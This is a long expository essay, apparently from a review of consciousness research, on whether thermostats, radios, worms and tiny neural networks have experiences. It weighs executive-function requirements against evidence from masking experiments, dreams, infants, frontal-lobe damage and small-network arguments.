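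The circuit behind the preference is also easy to rewire. Ransey, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse*, used modified fish proteins to add an electrical connection between the temperature-sensing neurons and the next neurons in the circuit. In six tests with 12 to 15 worms each, the altered worms headed for warmth, while ordinary worms went towards the cold. One extra connection replaced a preference the worm would otherwise have learned from experience, and no other part of the nervous system corrected for it. This shows how little circuitry the preference needs, but it doesn't prove that worms have no higher control, since altering a person's brain can also change what they want.

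The worm seems to have a good version of the lower level but no clear sign of the upper one. If experience requires supervisory control, neither the worm nor the thermostat has it. Some theorists require less. According to *What if worms were sentient?*, a definition by Ginsburg and Jablonka requires only that an animal integrate its sensations, use them to guide its actions and be able to learn flexibly by association, and *C. elegans* meets it. In *Homing in on consciousness in the nervous system*, Morsella, Godwin and colleagues build their theory around an imaginary conscious mammal that can be torn between approaching and avoiding something but cannot deliberately make itself hungry by imagining food. Unlike a theory that requires the full set of human executive functions, one that requires only conflicts of this kind could treat the worm and the thermostat differently.

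### Sensitivity and awareness

In *The Radical Plasticity Thesis*, the psychologist Axel Cleeremans (2011) gives a different explanation of what the thermostat lacks. He distinguishes being sensitive to something from being aware of it. A thermostat is clearly sensitive to temperature, because it responds in specific ways to changes in temperature. For Cleeremans, awareness also requires the system to know that it is sensitive to temperature and to care whether its surroundings are hot or cold, and the thermostat does neither.

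Cleeremans means both conditions, self-knowledge and caring, to be demanding. Someone could easily build a thermostat that constantly announces the temperature and its own switching, but he denies that it would be conscious, because the announcements are just one more process added to the switching. He thinks it would help if the thermostat cared about some temperatures more than others and had learned to do so. His full claim is that a system has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about its own representations in a way that has given them value for it.

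Cleeremans illustrated the self-knowledge part with a simulation. One neural network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9 from the segments of a digital display. A second network received the first one's internal activity and had to bet high or low on whether its answer was correct. He ran the simulation ten times, with 200 rounds of training each, and averaged the results. At first the second network did well by betting low every time, because the first was nearly always wrong. By about round 40 the first network's answers were well above chance, but the second one's bets were no better than chance. From then on both improved. Cleeremans likens the stage around round 40 to acting on unconscious knowledge, as when a person answers correctly but believes they are guessing.

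The simulation gives a usable standard for self-monitoring, because the second network learned which of the first network's internal states tended to go with correct answers. A radio that compares a station's code with a stored code can also detect a mistake, but it doesn't learn anything about its own reliability. By this standard, the radio is merely sensitive to radio signals. This too is an inference, since Cleeremans discusses thermostats and cameras, not radios. He doesn't regard his networks as conscious either, because they don't care about anything.

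Caring is hard to define. Cleeremans ties it to emotion and to motives such as surviving, mating and finding food. If caring has to be felt, saying that a thermostat doesn't care is another way of saying that it has no experience. If caring means only that learning has given some states more influence on behaviour than others, a learning thermostat already cares a little. Someone might imagine a system with memories and emotional values but no experience. Cleeremans replies that such a system would be a mere simulation, and he thinks that any real agent with motives it had developed itself would have experiences much like ours. He is stating his position here more than arguing for it, and he acknowledges that his verdict on thermostats and cameras rests partly on intuition.

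Cleeremans's theory also gives a reason to connect experience with control. When people start to learn something, their representations of it are too weak to affect behaviour much, so the representations need little control. After long practice, they are strong and reliable, and again need little control. In between, they are strong enough to influence behaviour but not yet reliable, and Cleeremans thinks that at this stage they most need control and are most likely to be conscious. A thermostat's one response is fixed when it is made, so it never goes through this middle stage. But he also holds that people can be fully aware of what they do automatically, though they usually don't need to be. So on his theory, a response's being automatic does not show that it is unconscious.

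### How confident the verdict can be

It is about as certain as anything in this subject that a basic thermostat lacks executive function, because engineers know every part of the device and what it does. There is slightly more doubt about the radio, and more still about a learning thermostat with a motion sensor. The doubt is about how much flexibility a process needs to count as inhibition or switching, not about how these devices work. Someone who sets the standard very low could say that they have a trace of both.

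The argument that these devices have no experiences also assumes that experience requires executive function. Suppose someone is 70% confident in that premise and 99% sure that the thermostat lacks executive function. Their confidence that it has no experiences should then be at least 69%. Becoming certain that it lacks executive function would raise that minimum only to 70%, while becoming 90% confident that experience requires executive function would raise it to 89%. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the premise about experience, and studying thermostats and radios more closely will not reduce it. The evidence has to come from beings we already know to have experiences, which in practice mostly means people.

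## Whether experience and executive control come apart in people

Psychologists have looked for cases where people have experience without executive control, or executive control without experience. Experience without control would refute the premise, applied to devices, that experience requires executive control, while control without experience would show only that control does not guarantee experience. Psychologists have run far more experiments on control without experience, because it is easier to hide a stimulus from someone than to switch off their self-control.

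### Stopping at a signal nobody saw

Experimenters usually hide a stimulus by masking it, which means flashing it very briefly and immediately covering it with another image. In *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, Van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues used masking to study inhibition. Nineteen students had to press a button as fast as they could to show which way an arrow pointed. A word then appeared for 29 milliseconds. If it was "stop", they had to cancel the response they had begun, and if it was a control word, such as "bluf", they had to carry on. On half the trials, strings of random consonants followed the word to mask it.

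| Measure | Visible word | Masked word |
|---|---|---|
| Responses withheld after "stop", first session | 54.2% | 2.8% |
| Responses withheld after the control word, first session | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Responses withheld after "stop", second session | 54.5% | 0.1% |
| Responses withheld after the control word, second session | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Change in speed after failing to stop, first session | 27 ms slower | 7 ms faster |

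The 54% reflects the design, because the experimenters kept adjusting the timing so that people would stop at about half of the visible signals. The masked signals hardly ever stopped anybody, and the small difference from the control word could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But the masked signals slowed people's responses (p = 0.001). Responses took about 520 milliseconds on average, and in the second session a masked "stop" delayed the slower half by about 26 milliseconds, while the faster half barely changed. A genuine stopping process should produce this pattern, because it needs about 300 milliseconds to take effect, and by then the fastest responses are already over.

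Electrodes on the scalp recorded an early wave of activity over the front of the brain that was about as large for masked signals as for visible ones (2.3 and 2.7 microvolts). People with a larger early wave after masked signals also slowed down more. A later wave, further back, was about a ninth as large for masked signals as for visible ones. That comparison is not quite fair, because it used visible trials on which people stopped and masked trials on which they didn't. People were more careful on the next trial after failing to stop at a visible signal, but not after failing to stop at a masked one. So the unseen signal seems to have started the process of stopping without people registering that they had made a mistake.

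An earlier study by the same group, *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009), reported that masked stop signals occasionally stopped people from responding at all. A brain-scanning study, *Unconscious activation of the prefrontal no-go network* (2010), found that unseen signals to withhold a response activated two frontal areas involved in inhibition. People whose inhibition network responded more also slowed down more.

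All of this depends on whether the signals were really invisible. Van Gaal and colleagues tested each student afterwards and excluded four who could tell a masked "stop" from the control word better than chance. They treated the other 15 as guessing. But each student made only 192 judgements, so the test could distinguish a student from someone guessing only if the student scored about 57% or more. The 15 averaged 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. As a group, they did slightly but reliably better than chance (t is about 3.6), so they were picking up a little information about the word.

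Correct guesses don't show that the students saw the masked word, because people can guess correctly from unconscious perception. A guessing test would then be too strict a test of whether a word went unseen. In a separate test, the students had to decide after each trial whether "stop" had appeared. They detected 99.6% of the visible signals and none of the masked ones. This test may be too lenient, because nobody had yet told them that the masked trials contained words, and someone who half-glimpsed something could reasonably have answered no. No method completely avoids this problem.

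### Unseen instructions and the limits of unconscious control

Lau and Passingham (2007), in *Unconscious activation of the cognitive control system in the human prefrontal cortex*, studied task preparation, which is closer to shifting than to inhibition. A square or a diamond signalled whether people should judge the sound or the meaning of the next word. A smaller square or diamond appeared just before this instruction and sometimes signalled the other task. When it did, people were slower and less accurate, even though they could identify the smaller shape only at chance level. Activity fell in the brain areas used for the instructed task and rose in those used for the other task, which suggests that people had started preparing for the wrong task and were not merely distracted.

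Leonard and Chiu explain in *What You Set Is Not What You See* that the scans came from 12 people, two of whom were excluded because they saw the supposedly hidden shapes better than the visible ones. With ten people, a failure to find any ability to see the hidden shapes is weak evidence that there was none. Lau and Passingham's best reply is that the interference was stronger when the shape was nearly invisible than when it was easier to see, which is the opposite of what occasional glimpses would produce. But the nearly invisible shapes also had longer to act, because they came 83 milliseconds before the instruction and the more visible ones only 16. Leonard and Chiu also suggest that the hidden shapes may have had an effect only because everyone was watching closely for squares and diamonds.

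This fits with Ansorge, Kunde and Kiefer (2014), who concluded from a review of masking research that unseen stimuli can influence how people carry out a task they have already prepared, but that setting up a new task depends on conscious vision. Lau and Passingham's volunteers already knew both tasks. In Norman and Shallice's terms, a hidden shape that favours one of them changes the competition among schemas, which needs no supervision. Sumner, Nachev and colleagues (2007), in *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action*, studied a more plainly automatic kind of inhibition, which masked stimuli trigger in healthy people without any instruction to stop. From two rare patients with tiny frontal lesions, they concluded that areas long associated with voluntary action are essential to this involuntary control. Frontal activity therefore does not guarantee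 that executive control is taking place.

The limit may not be as firm as Ansorge and colleagues suggest. In *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition*, the same hidden stimulus could mean "respond" on one trial and "don't respond" on the next. Hidden "don't respond" stimuli slowed people down or made them more likely to stop, which a fixed habit could not explain. But people still had to keep track of the changing rule, and the hidden stimulus only had to be processed according to it.

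More ambitious claims have replicated less well. Tal and Mudrik (2024) tried to repeat an experiment in which an unseen instruction had apparently determined whether people did arithmetic on digits or simply represented them. The original result, if correct, would have meant that people can switch tasks and calculate without awareness. They registered their plan in advance, checked more carefully whether people had seen the instruction or the digits, and did not find the effect in two experiments with high statistical power.

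Overriding a response seems especially hard without awareness. Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, describes a test that Persaud and Cowey gave to GW, a man with blindsight. After damage to his visual cortex, he could still respond to things in part of his visual field that he said he could not see. They asked him to say "up" when a stimulus was in the lower part of his vision and "down" when it was in the upper part. He did this correctly where he could see. In his blind area, he named the stimulus's actual position more often than chance, so the stimulus affected his answer but he could not reverse his response as instructed.

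Healthy people do something similar. When asked to complete "rea–" with any word except the one they have just seen, they mostly avoid "reason" if they saw it, but tend to write it if it was masked. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that this does not show that intentional action needs consciousness. People were told to avoid the word they had just seen, and because they were not aware of seeing one, "reason" did not seem to them to break the rule. His reply fits GW less well, because GW's instruction was about where the stimulus was, whether or not he had seen it.

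### Working memory for things people say they did not see

Soto and colleagues tested whether people can hold unseen information in mind. They flashed a masked patch of tilted stripes, waited several seconds, and then showed a visible patch. Participants judged whether the second patch was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the first, and rated how clearly they had seen the first. Their judgments of rotation were better than chance even when they rated the first patch as completely unseen.

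In *How best to study the function of consciousness?*, Samaha (2015) accepted that such results threaten the classical view that working memory is a function of consciousness, but noted that it has long been hard to be certain that somebody was completely unaware, since people who half-see a pattern may say they didn't see it. In *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid this problem by comparing patterns that people could distinguish equally well but felt more or less confident about. Confidence made no difference to how well they remembered the patterns. This shows that remembering something doesn't depend on feeling sure that one saw it, but it doesn't show that people can remember what they did not experience at all.

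In *Working Memory and Consciousness*, Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018) concluded that the evidence on vision did not support a store of unconscious working memory, although they thought there were other reasons to believe that working memory can operate on information people perceive unconsciously. A 2025 brain-scanning study, *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, found that unseen stimuli activated prefrontal areas but did not selectively shift people's attention. At most, all of these experiments show brief storage, which is only part of updating.

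The experiments on inhibition are the most convincing of the three groups, but they show at most that a particular act of control can begin without awareness of what triggered it. All the participants were awake, had consciously understood the instructions and were consciously trying to follow them. Someone who thinks that any system with executive function has experiences can accept every result, because the system in each case was a person who was having experiences at the time.

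### Dreams, damaged frontal lobes and infants

Dreams are the most familiar example of experience with little executive control. A dreamer may be late for an exam in a school that closed years ago and find that the corridor leads to a beach, without noticing the contradiction or remembering what the exam was for. During REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, parts of the prefrontal cortex used for planning and working memory are less active than during wakefulness.

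One objection is that the only evidence of experiences in dreams is what people report after waking. Dennett once suggested that the brain might assemble dreams without consciousness and insert them into memory, so that people wake up remembering experiences they never had. Some people can move their eyes in a prearranged pattern while asleep to show that they know they are dreaming, which is hard to explain if dreams exist only as memories. But these dreamers have the most control, since they remember the plan and carry it out at the right moment, so they are poor examples of experience without executive control. Ordinary dreamers have some control too, though it is poor, because they run away, argue and look for things. They also keep the capacity for normal control, which returns when they wake. Dreams are therefore strong evidence against the view that a system must be using executive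 function during an experience, but almost no evidence against the view that it must have the capacity.

Brain damage can remove the capacity itself. The patients who keep sorting cards by the old rule can still see the cards, and nobody supposes they have stopped feeling pain. In akinetic mutism, a more extreme condition, people lie awake with their eyes open but hardly move or speak. Damasio and Van Hoesen described a woman who developed it after a frontal lobe stroke and later recovered. She said she had been able to follow conversations but had felt no will to reply, and that nothing had mattered. If her memory was accurate, she had experiences for weeks with almost no goals of her own. But following a conversation takes working memory, so she had kept at least one component of executive function.

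Frontal damage can also affect perception slightly. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues found in 2009 that patients with prefrontal damage needed a longer gap between a digit and its mask before they could report seeing the digit. Defenders of prefrontal theories add that almost no patient loses the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides, and that the brain can reorganise around an injury. These replies are reasonable, but they make the theories harder to test.

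Babies have little executive function. After finding a toy under one cloth several times, many infants of eight to ten months will reach there again even when they have watched someone hide it under another. Newborns can do far less, yet most people think they feel hunger and pain. Babies cannot report their experiences, so the evidence is indirect. In 2013 Kouider and colleagues recorded brain activity in infants who were shown briefly flashed faces, and found a late, sustained response to faces that stayed on screen long enough to see. In adults, Dehaene's group takes a response like this as a sign of ignition. The response was present at five months, but weaker and slower than at a year or more. A workspace theorist could therefore say that young infants already have global availability, though they are years away from passing a Stroop test. Someone who thinks that experience requires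 the adult set of executive functions would have to deny that newborns feel anything.

### Children born without most of their cortex

The neuroscientist Björn Merker took this kind of case much further in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral cortex, usually because of damage before birth. Doctors often describe them as being in a vegetative state. Merker spent a week with five families and their children, aged ten months to five years. The children were awake and alert for parts of the day. They smiled and laughed when pleased, fussed or arched their backs when they weren't, and responded differently to familiar people, toys and tunes.

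Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness. He based this on the children's behaviour and on what he thought the brainstem does. An animal has to combine information about its surroundings, its needs and the movements it can make to choose its next action. Merker argued that structures in the upper brainstem bring this information together, and that experience comes with this arrangement.

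The usual reply is that smiling and crying might be reflexes. Animals that have lost their cortex can show what looks like rage, and researchers have long argued about whether they feel it. Many of the children also have some remaining cortex, which could contribute to their behavior. Rosenthal objects that Merker, in an earlier paper, and Morsella, in another, overlook the difference between a creature being conscious, meaning awake and responsive, and its mental states being conscious. The children are plainly awake and responsive, but parents and doctors disagree about whether their mental states are conscious.

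If Merker is right, the children have experiences without anything that a psychologist would recognise as executive function. On his account, experience still requires control, but at a lower and older level. The children select among competing needs, and that selection makes them conscious.

### Where in the brain conscious vision happens

Disputes about frontal damage and infants would be easier to settle if everyone agreed on whether conscious perception involves the front of the brain. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the Cogitate Consortium reported the largest attempt so far to find out. Supporters of two rival theories agreed on the tests in advance. Workspace theorists expect the prefrontal cortex to broadcast whatever a person is conscious of, while integrated information theory ties experience to physical causal structure and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Independent laboratories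 recorded brain activity in 256 people, using scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each.

The results went partly against both sides. Activity in the prefrontal cortex carried information about an image's category, such as whether it was a face, but little about other things people could see, such as which way the face was turned. Workspace theorists had also predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, but this mostly did not occur. Areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was there, as integrated information theory predicted, but they did not show the lasting synchrony that the theory also predicted. Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory, and Dehaene both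 signed the paper, which concludes that the findings challenge key tenets of both theories, but neither man gave up his theory.

The experiment didn't compare conscious with unconscious perception, because all the images were clearly visible. A brain area could respond to a visible face without contributing to the experience of it. The sustained activity at the back of the brain is still some evidence that an experience of a face can last without continuous help from the areas most involved in executive control.

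### Two arguments that consciousness is not the executive

Earl and Rosenthal both deny that consciousness carries out executive control, but for different reasons. Earl starts with introspection. When he wonders whether to go on reading or make coffee, he notices opposing impulses and then gets up and makes coffee, but he never observes the step in between. He argues that the same is true of remembering a name, finding the next word or moving one's attention, so people experience the results of mental processes but never the processes themselves. He concludes that consciousness is information and serves as the input to an unconscious "flexible response mechanism", which produces a response when habits are inadequate.

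He offers two main lines of evidence for this. First, what people are conscious of has the features that such a mechanism would need in its input. It is limited, mostly relevant to the task, and can be held for longer than the information that guides a hand to a cup. Second, flexible behaviour suffers when something is missing from consciousness. People with blindsight do not spontaneously act on what is in their blind area, and people who forget that they meant to buy milk drive straight home.

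Earl infers that consciousness plays no part in the process from the fact that people do not experience the process. This inference is weak, because people don't experience their neurons firing either, and their experiences may still consist of that firing. Dreams and mind wandering are also a problem for Earl. He calls them anomalous because they lack the controlled quality of the other activities on his list and have no obvious effect on behaviour, and he sets them aside. Yet he also says that the flexible response mechanism produces daydreams, so he could answer that it continues to run without a task. If it does not, people have experiences that are not input to any executive process.

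Rosenthal argues that a thought or desire gains very little by being conscious. A desire for food leads to thoughts about where to get some because of its content, which is the same whether or not the person is aware of the desire. He argues that reasoning depends on such connections between contents, so it can proceed rationally without consciousness. He treats executive function in the same way. When two desires conflict, the one with stronger connections to the person's other desires and beliefs can win. Even if a further state has to register the conflict, it need only represent that the two desires clash. On Rosenthal's theory, a desire is conscious only if the person also has a thought that *they* have that desire, and resolving a conflict does not require such a thought.

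Some of Rosenthal's evidence now looks weaker. He cited experiments in which people made better complex choices after being distracted than after thinking carefully, but a large replication attempt and meta-analysis in 2015 found no reliable advantage. He also cited Libet's finding that brain activity builds up before people become aware of deciding to move a finger. Earl cites the same finding, with a gap of about 350 milliseconds, but reports that when Trevena and Miller used a more specific measure of preparation, some decisions came before that preparation. Rosenthal's theoretical argument doesn't depend on these experiments, but it covers only thoughts, desires and intentions. He deliberately leaves out perception and sensation, and he thinks that animals without language often have conscious perceptions. So even if he is right, his argument leaves open whether conscious pain or conscious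 vision contributes to control.

Neither argument shows that something without an executive could have experiences, because information fed into a mechanism can exist only where the mechanism does, and a by-product can depend entirely on what produces it. But both arguments undermine inferring directly from something's executive control that it has experiences. On Earl's view, the mechanism that makes flexible decisions is unconscious, and on Rosenthal's, it could do nearly all of its work even if no thought or desire were ever conscious.

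### What is left of the premise about devices

Experience probably doesn't require executive function of the kind that laboratories test in adults. Dreamers hardly use it. Newborns hardly have it, so anyone who insists that experience requires it has to explain away much of what people otherwise believe about babies. All of these cases are consistent with a much weaker requirement, that a system be able to choose flexibly among competing needs or actions. Dreamers, infants and patients with frontal damage all have some of this ability, and if Merker is right, so do children with hardly any cortex.

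Requiring only flexible choice for experience, rather than full executive function, helps the case against simple devices because the weaker premise is more likely to be true. Anything with full executive function can also choose flexibly, so we should be at least as confident in the weaker requirement as in the stronger one. Someone might be 40% confident that experience requires full executive function, 75% confident that it requires flexible choice, and 99% sure that a thermostat has neither ability. They can then be at least 39% confident that the thermostat has no experiences if they rely on the stronger requirement, and at least 74% confident if they rely on the weaker one. The car radio, with its fixed priorities, does almost as badly as the thermostat on flexible choice, but the worm that ignores its favourite temperature when it is hungry may well meet that requirement.

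The remaining 25% is hard to reduce by studying people. Every person in these experiments, including the children Merker met, has a living nervous system that is always choosing between actions. A person who loses this ability completely also loses any means of reporting an experience, so observers can't tell whether the experience has gone too.

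## Whether a handful of connected units would meet the same criteria

A thermostat can't choose flexibly among competing needs, but an engineer could use a few parts to build a device that does something similar. This is awkward for anyone who thinks consciousness is just a certain kind of processing, because they have to say whether a very small system that does that processing is conscious.

*Consciousness & the small network argument* (Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner, 2007) considers several proposals about what makes a brain conscious and, for each, describes a network of no more than nine neurons that meets the stated criteria. Hardly anybody would call these networks conscious. If they aren't, the criteria are not sufficient for consciousness.

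The argument does not affect claims that a criterion is necessary for consciousness. If consciousness requires flexible choice, a basic thermostat is unconscious even if a few pounds' worth of extra parts would let it choose flexibly. But the cheaper those parts are, the stranger it seems that experience should depend on them.

### Networks of two to nine neurons

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it | Neurons |
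|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Two neurons, each connected to the other | 2 |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat: one neuron senses, the other switches the heater | 2 |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons that fire together | 3 |
| Competition that settles into resonance | Three input neurons, three competitors and one that controls vigilance | 7 |
| Complexity | Three weakly linked clusters of three | 9 |

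The seven-neuron network does the most. Each input neuron connects to all three competing neurons. When a pattern arrives, the competing neuron it excites most silences the other two and sends back the pattern it has learned. If the two patterns match closely enough, the layers resonate, meaning they keep each other active. Vigilance sets how close the match has to be. Herzog and colleagues note that such a network can learn and hold something in working memory. They also note that Stephen Grossberg, who developed the theory, holds that all conscious states are resonant but has not asserted that all resonant states are conscious. The example therefore doesn't refute him, but it shows that he still has much to explain.

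In recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed from research on vision, experience depends on feedback inside the brain. When an image reaches the eye, activity first sweeps forward through the visual areas towards the areas that control movement. Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that people see the image only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Masking fits this account. If a second image follows about 40 milliseconds after the first, its forward sweep interrupts the feedback about the first image, and people don't see the first image.

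*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* states the theory in a general form, in which a system is conscious if and only if it feeds information back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* reports strong evidence that such feedback may be necessary for consciousness, but says it is unclear whether it is sufficient. Sufficiency is hard to test because when people report no experience, the only evidence that they had one is the feedback itself.

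Taken literally, the general form implies that a car radio is conscious, because its automatic gain control feeds information back from a later stage to an earlier one.

The thermostat's case is less clear. Herzog and colleagues model it as a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from sensor to switch, because the loop runs through the room, not the device. But their model leaves out the thermostat's one bit of memory. In a mechanical thermostat, closing the contact strengthens the magnet's hold on it, and an electronic one typically gets its two limits by feeding part of its output back to its own input. Either could count as recurrent. Lamme was thinking of exchanges between visual areas that group the features of a scene into objects. Neither device does this, so if he requires grouping, feedback alone does not meet his criterion.

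### Attention, cognition, size and complexity

Herzog and colleagues considered four ingredients that people suggest adding, the first of which is attention. On one view, a driver becomes conscious of a road sign only when route planning requires attention to it. But a second group of neurons, possibly a very small one, can give a network attention by supplying one extra input that favours some signals over others.

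Cognition isn't enough for consciousness either, since a pocket calculator can find the square root of 2 and presumably isn't conscious. There is also evidence that attention and cognition can occur unconsciously in people, including an early report of van Gaal's experiments with masked stop signals.

They argue against the idea that consciousness needs a large number of neurons by imagining ten billion of them in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours. They see no obvious reason why this chain should be more capable of consciousness than a chain of three.

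Complexity is the most serious candidate, because networks with the same number of neurons can behave trivially or intricately depending on their connections. Herzog and colleagues took a measure that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998, which picks out clusters of neurons that are loosely connected to everything else and have many possible internal states. They then designed a nine-neuron network to score highly on it. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits, so it has 2^*p* possible states. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The total time is

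100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^*p* = 200 × (1 − 1/2^*p*) milliseconds,

which is always less than 200. With four bits, a cluster settles on one of 16 states in 187.5 milliseconds. With ten bits, it settles on one of 1,024 in 199.8.

This works as an objection to the measure, but it has little bearing on real neurons. The tenth vote would take about 0.2 milliseconds, while a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond. A unit with 1,024 precisely controlled states is also not very simple, so the design moves some of the network's complexity into its units.

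Herzog and colleagues think attention, feedback and complexity are necessary parts of some larger condition that nobody has yet stated in full, and they offer small networks as a benchmark for any theory that claims to have stated it. Their premise that these networks are unconscious is an intuition, much like Searle's premise that thermostats have no beliefs. Nobody can check it, because a network of seven neurons can't report anything.

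### A workspace with four or five units

Global workspace theory isn't in the table, but Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) extended the argument to it in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. They suggest that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent core would meet the theory's criteria. They don't specify the wiring, but in one version with only four units, one peripheral unit responds to heat and the other to noise, and each excites its own unit in the core. The core units inhibit each other, so only one can be active at a time. Each also excites itself, so the active unit stays active after its input stops. Both core units send their output back to both peripheral units.

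If a burst of heat arrives together with a faint noise, the core unit for heat suppresses the competing unit and stays on. Its signal then reaches the noise unit, which might become less sensitive as a result. The network has limited capacity, competition for entry, self-sustaining activity as in Dehaene's ignition, and a broadcast to every process. Heat and noise also share a route, whereas the radio's bulletin signal shares its route with no other signal. A few extra connections would fix this in the radio, though each part would still respond in only one way.

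Doerig and colleagues report that workspace theorists don't usually accept that such networks are conscious, and add that the immune system arguably has a workspace structure too. They raise a similar problem for higher-order theories such as Rosenthal's, on which a state is conscious if the person has a thought about being in it. If a "thought" is just a second stage of computation about the first, any two-stage computer program qualifies. If it means human thought, the theory doesn't specify which other creatures have an equivalent. Doerig and colleagues think most theories face this choice between a mechanism precise enough to build easily in a small system and one too vague to apply to unfamiliar systems.

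Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, describe a five-neuron workspace that can also act. Two sensory neurons feed a neuron that controls ignition, another neuron processes what gets through, and its output goes both to a neuron that moves a robotic limb and back to the sensory neurons. They list four conditions for consciousness on the workspace theory:

- The system has specialised modules that work in parallel.
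- The modules' representations compete to get through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the workspace influence which ones win.
- The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them consistent with one another.
- The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

In their view, the five neurons might come close to meeting all four, and a few more might complete the job.

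### A miniature executive

We can try to build executive function in the same way. Suppose a heating controller has a cold sensor, a heater unit, a warning light and a goal unit. A person who opens a window presses a button to turn on the goal unit. The goal unit excites itself, so it stays on until somebody presses the button again. The heater and the light each switch on only when their total input is at least 2, a number made up for this example.

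| Source of input when the room is cold | Heater | Warning light |
|---|---|---|
| Cold sensor | 3 | 1 |
| Goal unit, if on | −2 | +1 |
| Total with the goal unit off | 3 | 1 |
| Total with the goal unit on | 1 | 2 |

Cold turns on the heater when the goal unit is off, but only the light when it is on. This controller meets the strict standard for inhibition, which the thermostat and the radio's filter failed, because it has an established response with a real tendency to occur and a stored goal that holds it back. It also follows two different rules at different times. If a gauge on the controller's own battery replaced the button, the battery's charge would determine when saving power mattered more than warmth, and the controller would be choosing, in a minimal way, between competing needs.

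The controller can't cope with a situation that its designer didn't provide for, and coping with such situations is a large part of what Norman and Shallice's supervisory system is for. Four on-off units have only 16 combined states, and none of them amounts to looking for a blanket if the heater fails. Requiring a system to work out new responses to many unforeseen situations would therefore exclude very small networks without setting a minimum size. But newborns can hardly do this either, and a few units can meet the weaker requirement that does fit newborns, flexible choice among needs.

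### Accepting very simple experiences

Some theorists accept that tiny networks are conscious. Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as holding that each small network has some almost vanishing consciousness. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) presents a functional theory in which any network, however small, is conscious if it predicts its inputs, binds them together, estimates future value and learns actions from reward. The consciousness of such a small network may be very limited.

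Albantakis (2025) argues in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that anyone who accepts any complete theory of consciousness must also accept that the simplest system meeting its necessary and sufficient conditions is conscious. She works on integrated information theory, whose supporters accept that even two suitably connected units have a Φ above zero and some experience.

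Doerig and colleagues object that accepting conscious small networks leads to a form of panpsychism, on which all or most systems are conscious to some degree. This doesn't follow for every theory, because a tiny system can still be unusual. Most stones and puddles contain nothing like the four-unit workspace. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that evidence can't show where to draw the line among small systems. Researchers can compare a person who sees a face with a person who misses it, but they have no such comparison for a network of four units. Albantakis agrees that we can test theories only against our own experience. She thinks we should find the theory that best explains human experience in detail and then accept what it implies elsewhere. How much to trust a theory about untested systems is a matter of judgement, but confidence should fall as those systems become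 less like the ones on which it was tested.

If small systems can be conscious, it is also unclear how many subjects a large one contains. Connecting two conscious three-neuron systems might result in one experience, two, or several overlapping ones. Ten neurons that are all connected to one another contain 1,013 different groups of two or more, and twenty contain more than a million. If every group with feedback is conscious, a brain contains an enormous number of subjects, which leaves unexplained why a person seems to be only one. A theory that requires only feedback lacks the answer available under the 2023 theory, in which each complete set of its functions is a separate subject and a normally connected brain has just one set.

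This reply gives a principled reason to deny that the basic thermostat is conscious if the theory's original criteria already exclude it. The thermostat has no modules competing for a workspace and learns nothing from reward, so it fails the criteria of both the workspace theory and the 2023 theory without any special clause about thermostats. If feedback is enough for consciousness, the radio is conscious and the thermostat probably is too. Anyone who accepts the workspace theory on these terms must also accept that the four-unit network is conscious, which many people will find just as hard to believe.

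### Adding a requirement

Others add a condition that small networks can't meet. Albantakis calls it unscientific to add a minimum size, a complexity threshold or a restriction to living tissue "merely to avoid an uncomfortable implication". *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* calls such additions arbitrary "curve-fitting", because the theories don't predict them. If the only reason to require a million neurons is that a thermostat has fewer, the requirement excludes the thermostat by stipulation and doesn't help us find out whether it has experiences.

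But Albantakis's criticism applies only to conditions that lack independent support. Baars included the self-system, with its stable background of goals, in his theory in 1988, almost twenty years before Herzog and colleagues published their argument, so he can't have added it in response to their point about small networks. Still, the self-system condition may not exclude such networks, since a goal unit that stays on is already a stable background, though a very poor one.

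Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this the small model objection and have some sympathy with it. They point out that it affects most functional theories, because a good theory is simple and a small system can easily perform a simple set of functions. They treat the objection as a claim that consciousness has a further necessary condition, and ask whether there is a good scientific reason to require it. The candidates they consider are the ability to think, agency and a point of view. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they say a system has a point of view if it systematically distinguishes changes it caused from those that come from outside. They doubt that a small model could think, act as an agent or have a point of view in the relevant sense.

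Having a point of view seems the easiest of the three to build small. A thermostat could calculate how much warming its own heater should cause, subtract that from the warming it senses, and treat the rest as coming from outside. This would take only one more unit and a stored number. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in effect concede that this is easy. They write mainly about language agents, programs that use a language model to store beliefs, make plans and act, and say that engineers could give one a point of view by having it keep a list of the changes its actions cause. A small network could also keep a list of this kind, if the list were short.

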